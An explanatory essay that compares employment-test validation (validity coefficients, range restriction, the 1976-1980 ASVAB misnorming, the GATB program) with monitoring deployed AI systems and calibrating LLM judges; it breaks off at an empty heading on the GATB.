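# What Employment Test Validation Teaches About Monitoring Deployed AI

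## How employment tests are validated and how deployed AI is monitored

Employment test validation means gathering evidence that a hiring test gives an employer accurate information about how applicants will do the job. Psychologists who study work have developed its methods over roughly a century, and American courts and regulators have asked to see the results since the 1960s. Post-deployment monitoring of AI, a much newer practice, means repeatedly measuring an AI system's behaviour and effects after release, because tests before release miss a good deal. Both practices face the problem that people make decisions based on measurements and only later learn how things turned out.

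The Uniform Guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978 define a test as any procedure on which an employer bases an employment decision, including interviews, application forms and probation periods (Tippins, Oswald and McPhail, 2021, *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*). An algorithm that ranks résumés is therefore also a test. The profession's main guidance is the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), which the American Psychological Association has also adopted as an official statement. The *Principles* are not law, but courts have treated them as a technical authority and deferred to them, according to the California State Personnel Board's summary of an older edition.

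### A validation study, step by step

Take a company that hires people to answer customers' calls and wants to add a test to its hiring process. The study would go roughly like this:

1. The company starts with a job analysis, a systematic account of the job's tasks and of the abilities they need. For call handlers that might mean listening in on calls, interviewing supervisors, and asking staff how often each task comes up and how much harm a mistake does.
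2. It then chooses a predictor, the score it will use to decide, and a criterion, the later outcome that the score should forecast. The predictor might be a listening-comprehension test. The criterion might be supervisors' ratings, results in training, or the quality or quantity of work.
3. It collects scores and outcomes for the same people.
4. It calculates the correlation between the two.
5. If the correlation is strong enough to act on, the company sets a cut-off score. A high cut-off turns away more people who would have done well, and a low one lets in more who won't. The cut-off also settles what share of each group passes, which is what the four-fifths rule in the 1978 guidelines compares.
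6. It repeats the exercise when something has changed. Applicants may have learned the questions from each other, or half the calls may have become chat messages.

Step 3 can follow either of two designs described in *A Guide to Validating Employer Hiring and Development Practices* (Varghese and Clark, 2017). In a predictive study, every applicant takes the new test, but the company ignores the scores and hires by its old methods, such as résumés and interviews. Some months later (six in the guide's example), it collects performance data on the people it hired and correlates the data with their test scores. In a concurrent study, the company gives the test to its current employees and collects their performance data at about the same time.

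The concurrent design is quicker, and it does not require the employer to hire people who scored poorly. However, it tests current employees, who differ from applicants. The worst performers have often left, those who remain may score higher because of what they have learned on the job, and nobody's livelihood depends on the result. A predictive study comes closer to testing what an employer wants to know, which is whether an applicant's score predicts later job performance.

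Varghese and Clark give a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 30 employees, and ideally 10% of the workforce in question, or 50 people in a unit of 500. Thirty is very few, because if the true correlation is 0.3, a study that size has only about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. An observed correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6. It takes about 85 people to raise the chance of a significant result to 80%. The 10% rule doesn't help much, because the precision of a correlation depends almost entirely on how many people the company measures, rather than on their share of the workforce.

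### What counts as evidence, and what validity belongs to

Criterion-related evidence, which comes from correlating scores with outcomes, is the kind that most resembles monitoring. An employer can also rely on content evidence, which shows that the test is a fair sample of the work, such as typing for a typist or fixing a bug for a programmer. This evidence is based on job analysis and expert judgement and doesn't use outcome data. Construct evidence concerns an underlying trait, such as conscientiousness or reading comprehension. The employer has to show that the job needs the trait and that the test measures it. Scores should agree with other measures of the trait and shouldn't mostly reflect something else, like familiarity with computers.

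Each kind of evidence has a weakness that another can offset. A work sample can look exactly like the job and still fail to separate good workers from poor ones. A correlation can be strong for reasons unrelated to the job, which is a current concern with algorithms that search thousands of variables for predictors. A careful employer will therefore usually want more than one kind.

Validation evidence supports a particular use of a test's scores, not the test in general. A reading test may predict performance well among insurance claims handlers but not at all among warehouse pickers, even with the same questions and scoring. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far evidence from some jobs can stand in for evidence from others, a question called validity generalization. Tippins and colleagues apply the same reasoning to new technology. A video interview or an online game is a format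 that can measure many different traits, so it makes no sense to call the format valid.

Philosophers disagree about whether validity is a property of a test or of how someone interprets or uses its scores. On the first view, validity depends on whether the trait causes the scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes both views, treats them as complementary, and works with the second, which yields a usable procedure. An evaluator states the inference exactly, lists the conditions under which it would hold, looks for evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the claim to what the evidence supports. For the call centre, "this test finds good employees" might shrink to "this test forecasts supervisors' ratings in the first six months, for phone work, at this site".

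### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

The validity coefficient, r, is the correlation between a predictor, such as test scores, and a criterion, such as job performance. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in performance that is associated with variation in scores, so an r of 0.3 corresponds to 9%.

The table below gives a fairer picture. It divides applicants into fifths by score and assumes that scores and performance each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3.

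| Applicants' test score | Share who would perform in the better half | Share who would perform in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 67% | 33% |
| Second fifth | 57% | 24% |
| Middle fifth | 50% | 19% |
| Fourth fifth | 43% | 15% |
| Bottom fifth | 33% | 10% |

A company that hires 100 people at random from this pool gets about 50 from the better-performing half. If it hires 100 from the top fifth of scorers, it gets about 67. This gain helps an employer who hires many people, but the test serves individual applicants much less well, because a third of those in the bottom fifth would have performed better than the median. The table also averages over everybody, and the same score can accompany different outcomes in different groups, which psychologists call differential prediction.

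### Range restriction

The employer in the table knows how everyone would have performed. Real employers see outcomes only for the people they hired, and if they hired on the test, those people all have fairly high scores. Within that narrow range, the link between score and performance looks weaker than it is across the whole pool, an effect called range restriction. Similarly, studying only professional basketball players could make height seem less important to the sport than it is.

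The standard correction is

r_c = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the people hired, r_c is the estimate for all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. Suppose a company finds r = 0.25 among its staff, and applicants' scores spread 1.5 times as widely as staff scores. (Hiring the top 63% or so of scorers would produce about that ratio.) The numerator is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. The denominator is √(1 + 0.0625 × 1.25), or about 1.038. So r_c comes to about 0.36.

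The formula assumes that one straight line relates scores to performance throughout the applicant pool, and that performance scatters around that line by the same amount everywhere. If both variables are measured in units of their standard deviation among those hired, the line has slope r and the scatter has variance 1 − r². In the full pool, scores have standard deviation u, so performance has variance r²u² + 1 − r², or 1 + r²(u² − 1). A correlation equals the slope times the standard deviation of scores, divided by the standard deviation of performance, so the correlation in the full pool is ru/√(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

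If the line bends below the cut-off, where the company has no data, the corrected figure is wrong and the company cannot detect the error from its data. The formula also assumes that the company selected directly on the test. Selection on something only related to the test, such as an interview, requires a different correction. The corrected figure also depends heavily on u. With u = 2 instead of 1.5, the same observed 0.25 becomes 0.46, so an employer or test vendor who has to guess the applicants' spread can make a modest result look strong by guessing high.

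### When the criterion is the problem

Correcting the correlation does not fix a bad criterion. A criterion is deficient when it leaves out part of what matters. If the call centre counts only how many customers each person serves, it misses whether those customers got any help, and a test that predicts this count may select people who end calls quickly. Varghese and Clark use nearly the same example when they recommend quality of interaction over quantity for customer-service jobs.

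A criterion is contaminated when it is affected by factors other than the performance it is meant to measure. Sales figures are often contaminated by territory, since two equally good representatives will sell very different amounts if one covers a rich city and the other a poor rural area. If territory is unrelated to test scores, it adds noise and lowers the correlation between scores and sales. If managers give high scorers the better territories, it raises the correlation, and the test seems to predict success that partly came from the territories. The second case is more dangerous because people are less likely to investigate a high correlation.

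AI recruitment systems run into both problems because their developers usually train and grade them on whatever a platform records. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review built around 40 representative works, note that clicks and application rates reflect a mix of which jobs the platform showed, what people wanted and what they were qualified for. A system can get better at predicting clicks without improving hiring. Zhao and Wei therefore treat an improvement on a company's stored records as evidence about that prediction task, not as proof of better hiring or job performance.

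### What monitoring a deployed system consists of

An AI system in use raises all these questions again, along with some new ones. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent account, and draws on three workshops that staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in 2025 and their review of 87 papers. It defines monitoring as any measurement of a system and its immediate surroundings once the system is at least partly in operation. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still functions as intended, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects. A psychologist who validates tests would recognise the first and third, and perhaps part of the last, but server uptime and attacks by hackers have no real counterpart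 in a hiring study.

In practice, most monitoring that bears on validity looks at inputs, outputs, outcomes or incidents.

Inputs are usually the easiest thing to monitor. Drift is a change over time in inputs, users, the system or the criterion that makes earlier evidence unreliable. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three forms of drift in medical prediction. A hospital may start to see older patients, while patients of a given age and condition face the same risks as before (covariate shift). Flu season may make an illness more common without changing how it presents (label shift). Or the relationship between symptoms and diagnosis may change, for instance after new medical guidelines (concept drift). An input monitor can detect the shift toward older patients, but it cannot by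 itself detect concept drift, in which the inputs look the same as before. Concept drift is the form closest to a hiring test that is no longer predictive.

Dolin and colleagues propose a formal test of whether drift has harmed a model's performance. Let M₀ be the model's accuracy (or another performance measure) before deployment, M₁ the same measure now, and τ the largest drop that users could tolerate. The monitor raises an alarm when M₀ − M₁ exceeds τ by more than chance would explain. This is better than relying on clinicians to notice now and then that something seems off. However, the test requires the correct answers for recent cases, which often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never come. An average can also hide a decline within one group of patients. Dolin and colleagues limit the proposal to predictive models and exclude generative ones, on the grounds that monitoring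 is still unsolved even for the simpler predictive kind.

Output quality is harder to measure for an open-ended generative model, one that produces text, code or actions for many purposes with no fixed set of possible outputs. There is seldom a single right answer, so operators take samples and have people grade them, or use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. An LLM judge can keep up with a large service, which human graders can't, but its grades are themselves a measurement that somebody should validate. Participants in NIST's workshops were still asking how to combine the two methods.

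Outcomes show whether the system achieved its purpose, such as whether the patient recovered, the customer's problem went away, or the code still worked a month later. They are the closest equivalent to the criterion in a validation study, but operators often don't have them. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) treat delayed or missing answers as normal in deployment. They propose that auditors estimate the risk that a system is violating a stated requirement, and report how uncertain that estimate is, instead of giving a simple pass or fail. This only works when the requirement can be written precisely, and they concede that safety mostly lacks such a specification.

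Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor basis for comparing systems. Suppose one chatbot has 20 reported failures in a million conversations and another has 5 in a hundred thousand. The first has four times as many reports but less than half the failure rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in self-driving cars. US crash reports contain duplicates and unverified details, companies differ in how much they learn about their own crashes, and the counts don't include mileage. Adding mileage helps, as in a study of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no human at the wheel, but the comparison with human drivers still depends on matching roads and conditions and on data that only the operator holds.

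### Who requires monitoring, and who only recommends it

Article 72, in *Chapter IX* of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, including many recruitment tools, to collect and review experience from the systems' use so that they can spot any need for immediate correction. They must follow a written monitoring plan. The original text also required the European Commission to lay down a binding template for that plan by 2 February 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since late July, dropped the binding template but kept the plan compulsory. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with an optional template.

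It is not entirely clear when the monitoring duty starts. The Omnibus postponed the core rules for high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems are high-risk. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Omnibus set no new date for the monitoring duty in Article 72, which is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, concludes that the duty has applied to many of the product-related systems since 2 August 2026. That may be formally correct, but the duty seems unlikely to have much force before the classification rules apply, so the effective start date for a hiring tool is probably December 2027.

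The high-risk rules also exempt systems already on the market at the relevant date unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption looks odd from the standpoint of test validation, because an unchanged hiring test can lose its validity when the job changes or different people apply. An AI system can drift in the same way without a change in design, and that drift alone does not end the exemption.

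Rao and colleagues cite a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, as the source of continuous-monitoring requirements for US federal agencies. The Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for medical software encourage companies to track performance in real use. This encouragement seems to have had a limited effect, since Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the agency. NIST calls monitoring a crucial practice for confident adoption of AI, but its 2026 report mostly lists unresolved difficulties and sets no standard. One workshop participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against".

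### Two forms of the analogy

Employment testing bears on AI in two different ways, and it is easy to slide from one to the other without noticing.

| | The AI is the test | The AI is the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what gets a score | People, such as applicants or patients | A model, or a system built on one |
| Predictor | The algorithm's rating of a person | The model's result on a benchmark or other evaluation |
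| Criterion | Job performance, later illness | Usefulness and safety in deployment |
| Job analysis | The tasks of the job people apply for | The tasks users bring to the system |
| Missing outcomes | People the employer turned away | Models the developer never released |

When an AI system is itself the employment test, the methods of test validation apply to it almost directly. A program that scores video interviews is a selection procedure, so job analysis, criteria and validity coefficients are as relevant to it as to any other test. Tippins and colleagues call on psychologists to hold such tools to the existing professional standards, and SIOP (2024), in a statement on artificial intelligence, tells employers to ensure that AI-based assessments meet its basic criteria. The main difficulty is getting the evidence. Many vendors publish little about how they built their tools or how well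 the scores predict anything. When they do report accuracy, it is often accuracy on a "test set", a portion of the data that developers hold back from training. This shows that the algorithm can predict the outcome recorded in the data for people it wasn't trained on. If that outcome was a deficient or contaminated criterion, the algorithm has learned to predict the flawed criterion.

If an AI is treated as a job candidate, its evaluation before release corresponds to the hiring test and its deployment to the job. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare models to test takers and benchmark problems to test items. For a benchmark score to predict how a model will do on new problems, they say, the model must not have been able to learn from the evaluation data, the problems must be independent draws from one fixed population, and there must be enough of them. Even then, the score only supports claims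 about more problems of the same kind. Results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, can show that a model will do well on further ImageNet photographs, but a claim about recognising images in general needs further argument. Claims about deployment need still more support, because users do not draw their requests from the benchmark's population, and their requests change once they learn what the model can do.

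An employer can correlate scores with outcomes across hundreds of workers, but a developer who wants a validity coefficient for a benchmark has a few dozen models at best. Many of those models are closely related, and the developer has outcome data only for the ones it chose to release. This is range restriction again, with a sample near the size at which the call centre's study would probably have found nothing. The developer can instead correlate scores with outcomes across tasks for a single model, to see whether it does better work in deployment on the kinds of task where it scored well. That can be useful, but it doesn't show which model to pick.

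Some products take both forms at once. A company that builds an interview-scoring tool on a general-purpose language model probably chose the model partly for its benchmark results. Those results are evidence about the model as a candidate, but they don't indicate whether the tool's scores predict applicants' job performance. A new version of the model can also suddenly change those scores, even when the job stays the same.

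## The US military's entrance test, misscaled from 1976 to 1980

Putting a new version of a test on the wrong scale can shift scores even when the job and the applicants stay the same. The US military made this mistake in January 1976 with new forms of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), the set of tests that helps decide who may enlist and which jobs they may train for. The table that converted raw scores into percentiles gave weak applicants percentiles that were too high. Officials noticed odd results within about three months but did not fully correct the table until October 1980. By then the services had enlisted hundreds of thousands of people who should have failed.

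### How a raw score becomes a percentile

The main enlistment score is the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which the military calculates from a few of the ASVAB's subtests. In 1976 these covered word knowledge, arithmetic and spatial relationships. One form of a test may be harder than another, so the number of right answers is not enough to compare applicants. Norming converts that number to a percentile in a population whose scores are known. For the AFQT this population was the 11.7 million men in uniform on 31 December 1944, so an applicant at the 50th percentile in 1976 was supposed to match the middle of that force.

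Nobody could retest those men, so psychologists had to carry the scale forward from each form to the next, which is called equating. The usual method works like this:

1. Give the same people the new form and an older test that is already on the scale. Half of them take the older test first, so that practice doesn't favour either one.
2. For each raw score on the new form, find the share of the group who scored at or below it.
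3. Find the score on the older test that the same share scored at or below.
4. Give the new raw score the percentile that the older score already has.

Suppose 30% of the group score 25 or less on the new form, and 30% score 31 or less on the older test. Then 25 on the new form matches 31 on the older one. If 31 on the older test corresponds to the 21st percentile of the wartime force, so does 25 on the new form. The group needs enough people at every level of ability, but it doesn't have to match the wartime force exactly, because the same people take both tests.

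Testing everybody twice takes time, so test designers can instead give each form to a different group and include some identical questions, called anchor items, in both forms. Results on the anchor items show how much the groups differ in ability. Any remaining gap between the groups' scores comes from a difference in difficulty between the forms.

Here is what a faulty table does to five imaginary applicants when the minimum standard is the 31st percentile:

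| Applicant | Raw score | Correct percentile | Percentile from the faulty table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 62 | 66 |
| B | 33 | 45 | 56 |
| C | 29 | 34 | 49 |
| D | 25 | 21 | 37 |
| E | 21 | 11 | 27 |

The correct table admits A, B and C, and the faulty one also admits D. Both columns put the five in the same order, so a rank correlation between scores and later performance would be identical. An ordinary correlation would change a little, because the faulty table stretches some parts of the scale more than others. A validation study could therefore report that the test works well while the cut-off admits people the correct table would reject.

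### A rushed conversion table

In May 1974 the Defense Department decided that all the services should use one test, and William Brehm, the assistant secretary in charge, wanted it in use by September 1975. The ASVAB Working Group's *History of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB)* (1980), written by the psychologists and officers who developed the test, describes the arguments over this deadline. The Navy wanted to wait until June 1976 to check whether scores predicted success in its training schools. Brehm allowed a one-month delay, commenting "OK, but I don't like the delay". Then in July 1975 the Army asked for easier questions, which stopped the printing and pushed the start to 1 January 1976. The Navy's objection was about validation, but the test's actual problem was in its norming.

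The services collected the norming data in October 1975. An Air Force laboratory requested the computer analysis on 7 October, before all the data had arrived, and wanted it finished by 10 November. After balancing the sample across levels of ability, the laboratory had only 460 to 610 people for each form.

It also used two different reference tests. Recruits took the AFQT from an older ASVAB form, while for low-scoring applicants the laboratory used their results on an Army test then used to decide whether they could enlist. If recruiters had coached applicants on the Army test, their scores would have been inflated, and matching the new form to those scores would have made the table too generous. Army psychologists later found a pattern of correlations in the data suggesting that testers may also have cut the time short. People who run out of time get low raw scores, and a table based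 on their results rates those raw scores too highly. In its account, the Working Group doesn't settle on one cause.

### Why the correction took four years

By April 1976 most of the services were reporting more recruits in Categories I and II, the military's labels for people at or above the 65th percentile. The Working Group considered whether the table was wrong or questions had leaked. Its members soon agreed that the top of the scale needed adjustment but disagreed about the bottom. A study of 3,300 Marine recruits by the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), which does research for the Navy and Marine Corps, found that the table overestimated ability across the whole range. Others replied that the number of recruits in Category IV, which runs from the 10th to the 30th percentile, had not risen.

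This was a poor check because the figures depended on the scale officials were testing. A generous table moves people from Category V, whom the law bars from enlisting, into Category IV, but it also moves people from Category IV into Category III. The number in Category IV can therefore stay flat or fall while weaker recruits are coming in.

The services agreed on a new table, which took effect in September 1976. It raised the requirements for the top two categories and changed the lower ones only slightly. CNA later called it a negotiated position between conflicting analyses and "almost certainly incorrect". Notes of a July 1976 telephone call between Navy and Army scientists include a column of scores labelled as probably acceptable to an "Army policy maker". The services did not adopt those scores, and Louis Ruberton, of Army headquarters, insisted in 1980 that the supply of recruits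 had played no part in the decision.

According to CNA's *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*, General Robert Barrow, then in charge of Marine recruit training, told the analyst Bill Sims that the recruits seemed "slow, really slow" to drill instructors, even though the test results supposedly showed they were the brightest intake ever. This was only an impression, but it didn't depend on the conversion table.

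The sceptics had some good reasons to doubt the early studies. Marine recruits had already passed a selection test, so studies of them could show little about the lowest scorers, and some of the comparison tests differed from the AFQT in content. An Air Force study in 1978 produced a much stricter table, but its data contained miscoded scores and the laboratory never published a report. The Working Group also expected to replace the 1976 forms soon, so repairing them seemed less urgent.

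In spring 1979 Sims ran a study designed to check the official table. Marine recruits took both the current forms and AFQT-7A, which all the services had used from 1960 to 1973, with the order balanced across recruits. The results suggested that the official table gave scores that were much too high. Sims recalled that the Working Group found no obvious flaw in the study but considered the error so large that other researchers should replicate the work first.

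The Army then tested about 5,000 male applicants. They covered the full range of ability, but some might have seen leaked ASVAB questions, and they had little reason to try hard on the reference test. The Educational Testing Service set out to test 3,000 high-school boys, who had probably not been coached but were younger and less varied than the wartime force. Using both samples was sensible because agreement between groups with such different weaknesses would be hard to dismiss.

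The Pentagon told Congress about the scaling error in February 1980. *Scaling Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) Form 8AX* (Maier and Grafton, 1981) dates the correction to 1 October 1980, when new forms came into use.

### How large the error was

CNA now says that low-end scores were 15 to 17 percentile points too high and that the services enlisted about 360,000 people who should have been ineligible. The Working Group's account, written in March 1980, reports that CNA's 1978 analysis put the error at about 6 points in the lower percentiles and that its 1979 study found a much larger error, but it does not give the 15-to-17-point figure. The Army's results for the lower half of the scale fell between the official table and CNA's 1979 version. The follow-up studies therefore supported CNA on the direction of the error before anyone had agreed on its size.

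The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) cites two Defense Department reports from 1980 for a figure of approximately 250,000 recruits who would not have qualified under the traditional standards. That is probably too low. *The "Misnorming" of the U.S. Military's Entrance Examination* (Angrist, 1993) quotes an estimate that such recruits made up 25.6% of the men who enlisted between 1976 and 1980. At that rate, 250,000 would imply fewer than a million male recruits in total. Angrist's records suggest roughly a million aged 17 to 21 alone, and the services also took older men. CNA's figure of 360,000 would imply about 1.4 million, which is at least possible.

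By the same estimate, the share was 41% among Black men who enlisted, so correcting the table closed off a job that many Black men would otherwise have got. The error also made the Pentagon's reports on the quality of its volunteers unreliable while Congress was debating whether the military could work without a draft. Congress responded by capping Category IV at 20% of recruits, according to CNA.

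Recruiters also inflated scores by coaching applicants. Sims found a way to identify recruiters who were cheating, and the Marine Corps acted on it. A bad conversion table adds the same amount to the score of everyone with the same raw score, but coaching helps only some applicants, so it changes their order and makes the test a weaker predictor. A new conversion table can't correct that. Coaching also made the original error harder to diagnose, because leaked questions could also explain the high scores.

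Very small changes to the test materials later shifted scores again. Maier and Hiatt (1986), in *Evaluating the Appropriateness of the Numerical Operations and Math Knowledge Subtests*, examined an AFQT subtest that gave people three minutes to do 50 simple sums. In a 1980 national study, young people had to fill in circles on the answer sheet, while military applicants filled in rectangles. Circles take longer to fill in, so the young people's scores were too low. A less readable typeface in the 1984 test booklets then lowered AFQT scores by about 2 percentile points. Applicants had also learned legitimate tricks for working faster, which inflated AFQT scores by up to 3 points. Maier and Hiatt recommended dropping the subtest, because applicants used the tricks to different degrees and any average correction would be unfair to some.

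### Measuring the job itself

When Congress learned of the error, it wanted to know how badly the wrongly admitted recruits were doing. The Pentagon could not say, because it had mostly assumed that ASVAB scores were related to job performance. In 1980 it began the Job Performance Measurement Project, which tested more than 15,000 troops in about 30 entry-level jobs over the next decade.

Until then the services had usually validated the ASVAB against grades in military training. These grades were easy to get and fairly reliable, and training failures cost money. But the National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) explains why they were a weak criterion. They came largely from written tests, so they probably depended more on verbal ability than the job did, and they could leave out equipment handling altogether. Because the ASVAB was also a written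 test, part of its correlation with the grades may only have reflected skill at taking written tests. Civilian employers had similar habits, and the National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991) describes training grades and supervisors' ratings as measures of convenience.

The project's benchmark was a hands-on test, in which troops did real tasks while an examiner watched. Researchers started from the services' own lists of job tasks. After removing duplicates and outdated entries, they had 300 to 400 tasks for each job, and they chose about 15. They broke each task into steps an examiner could observe, and worked out which equipment and manuals it needed. They also tried cheaper substitutes, including interviews, simulations, written tests of job knowledge, and ratings by supervisors and peers.

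The National Research Council concluded that the ASVAB was a reasonably valid predictor of hands-on performance. The table shows how much its validity varied by task among Marine riflemen. It uses the General Technical score, a combination of ASVAB subtests that the Marine Corps used to assign people to infantry jobs. Reliability is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. The last column is the validity coefficient divided by the square root of the reliability, a rough estimate of what the coefficient would be if the task scores contained no random error.

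| Task | Reliability | Correlation with General Technical score | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land navigation | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Squad automatic weapon | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Firing a rifle | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Hand grenades | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The automatic-weapon result looks poor mainly because the hands-on score was noisy. The low correlation for the rifle seems to be real, and a paper test is a weak predictor of shooting skill. A hands-on test is a better criterion than a training grade, but someone still has to check its reliability.

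The project also had the weakness that its tests mostly measured how Marines ranked against each other, even though it grew out of a scandal about the level of scores. Its designers chose tasks that would spread people out and avoided those that nearly everyone would pass or fail. This is a good way to obtain correlations, but the scores can't show whether any given Marine is competent. The National Research Council's committee argued that the tests should have measured mastery of the job, since the Pentagon wanted to know how high its entry standard needed to be.

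### What the mistaken recruits revealed

Employers normally have no outcome data for people below the cut-off, a problem called range restriction, but the error led the military to hire a huge number of them. Navy researchers compared several thousand of these recruits with a fully qualified group and found that the Navy's standards, if correctly applied, would have screened out the people with the worst records of promotion and retention. This comparison is better evidence for a cut-off than any formula that extrapolates from people who passed.

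This evidence is still imperfect, because promotion and retention are again measures chosen for convenience and some of the recruits may have had coaching. Where mistakes do little harm, an organisation can collect cleaner data of this kind by deliberately accepting a small random sample from below the cutoff. For instance, a company that uses an automatic grader to block weak chatbot answers could send some of the blocked ones to human reviewers.

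### The same problem with LLM judges

LLM judges give scores too, and developers often choose a judge by checking whether it ranks responses as people do. Like a validity coefficient, this check can't detect scores that are all too high or too low by the same amount. Suppose a person gives five responses 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 9, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rankings agree perfectly, but if 7 is the pass mark, the person accepts three responses and the judge accepts none.

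Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, measured how much this matters in practice. They had 4,501 AI responses to workplace tasks, each rated by someone who reported experience in the occupation, and compared these ratings with those from 33 judge configurations that differed in model, prompt, examples and other settings. A score of 7 meant the response was usable without edits.

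The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses. The judges accepted anywhere from 3.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 97.9% (Llama-3.3-70B, which gave almost everything the same score), with a median of 43.9%. A judge's accuracy at ranking responses poorly predicted how many it would accept. When a worker had preferred one of two responses, Opus and one specially trained judge agreed with the worker almost equally often, about 60% of the time with ties counted as half, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart on a nine-point scale. A developer who switched between these two judges could report a large fall or rise in quality even if the product had not changed.

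Changing the procedure can have a similar effect even when the judge stays the same. When Lyu and Thompson's specially trained judge graded responses one at a time, its scores averaged 1.21 points above the workers'. When it graded them in groups, with worked examples and a shorter answer format, its scores averaged 0.65 points below. Its accuracy at ranking individual responses rose from 59.6% to 65.8%, but the correlation between its average scores for occupations and the workers' averages fell from 0.25 to 0.09. A team that chose the second procedure for its ranking accuracy would have made its comparisons between occupations worse.

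The parallel with the ASVAB is inexact because the faulty table left the order of applicants unchanged, whereas a change of judge usually alters both the order and the level of scores. The judges were also mediocre at ranking responses, and a simple word-count model trained on workers' ratings did nearly as well as the best of them. Some of the disagreement may come from the workers, since each response had only one human rating, but random disagreement among workers can't explain such a wide range of acceptance rates on the same responses.

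Recalibration, the equivalent of a new conversion table, fixes part of the problem. Lyu and Thompson could remove almost all of the average error by adjusting the judges' scores to match workers' ratings, but applying the pass mark to the adjusted scores still left a typical error of 10.7 percentage points in the share accepted. Calibrating directly to the chance that a worker would accept a response cut the overall error to 0.1 points or less, but a constant guess based on the workers' acceptance rate did about as well overall without using the responses. The adjusted scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, so a judge can estimate the overall acceptance rate accurately and still be little use for deciding which responses to block.

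### What a fixed anchor set would catch

A developer can use anchor items by keeping a set of responses with human ratings and regrading them whenever the judge or its prompt changes. Because the responses haven't changed, any shift in their scores must come from the grading. The set should include plenty of weak and borderline responses, since the ASVAB error was worst at the low end and an average could have hidden it. The set also needs to be fairly large. With 400 responses and an acceptance rate near 60%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a jump from 61% to 78%. A 2-point margin takes about 2,300 responses.

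If the judge grades responses in groups, the developer should keep the anchors in the same groups and the same order every time, because a response's score may depend on the responses around it. An unchanged judge could score the anchors differently if they were mixed with live responses.

A developer cannot use stored responses to detect the effect of a change in the test harness, the software that gives tasks to a model and collects its answers, because the responses were produced before the change. A new time limit or answer format affects what the model produces, much as the circles on the answer sheet affected how test-takers performed. To detect such an effect, the developer has to keep an old model and run it in both the old and the new harness. If its score changes by more than it normally varies between runs, the harness is probably the cause.

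Both checks would miss other problems. A new model may write in a style that the judge overrates and that no stored response contains. Users may start asking for different things, or become harder to please, while the human ratings in the set stay the same. And if the anchors leak into a model's training data, the judge's grades for the stored responses won't change, but the model may do better on those tasks than on others, like an applicant whose recruiter has shared the test questions. The developer therefore needs to keep adding newly rated responses from live use, and to use the old and new sets together for long enough to link their scales.

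## One aptitude test for thousands of jobs: the GATB

The ASVAB's conversion table was wrong, but the military was at least using the test for its intended purpose. The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) raised a different problem. In the 1980s the US Employment Service, the part of the Department of Labor that supports state job centres, began promoting this old test for ranking job applicants. It promoted the test for about 12,000 jobs, practically every job in the American economy, although researchers had studied it in only about 500 of them.

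### From 500 jobs to 12,000

The GATB produces three main scores: cognitive (general, verbal and numerical ability), perceptual (skills such as spotting differences between shapes) and psychomotor (coordination and dexterity). Job centres had owned the test for decades but rarely used it to choose whom to send to employers. Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), gives two reasons. The centres compared scores with several low cut-offs, which discarded most of the information in the scores, and the employment service had validated the test for only a few hundred jobs.

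By 1980 new statistical research had convinced the service that the GATB could predict performance in virtually all jobs. The National Academies' chapter *The VG-GATB Program* describes the system that followed. Staff assigned every job to one of five broad families, and each applicant got a score for each family. When an employer had a vacancy, staff called in applicants on file, starting with the highest scores and giving some priority to veterans. Forty states eventually tried this in at least one office, often alongside their older procedures.

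The service promoted the test with extremely optimistic reports. In one, a private consulting firm said that better use of the test could raise the productivity of American industry by 50 to 100 billion dollars in the coming year. There was little evidence from actual use, because budget cuts had derailed an ambitious plan for pilot studies and most offices only compared the number of placements before and after the change, during a recession and large staff cuts. The service was therefore extending the test to thousands of unstudied jobs without collecting much of the data that could have shown whether the extension worked.

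### Why small studies disagree

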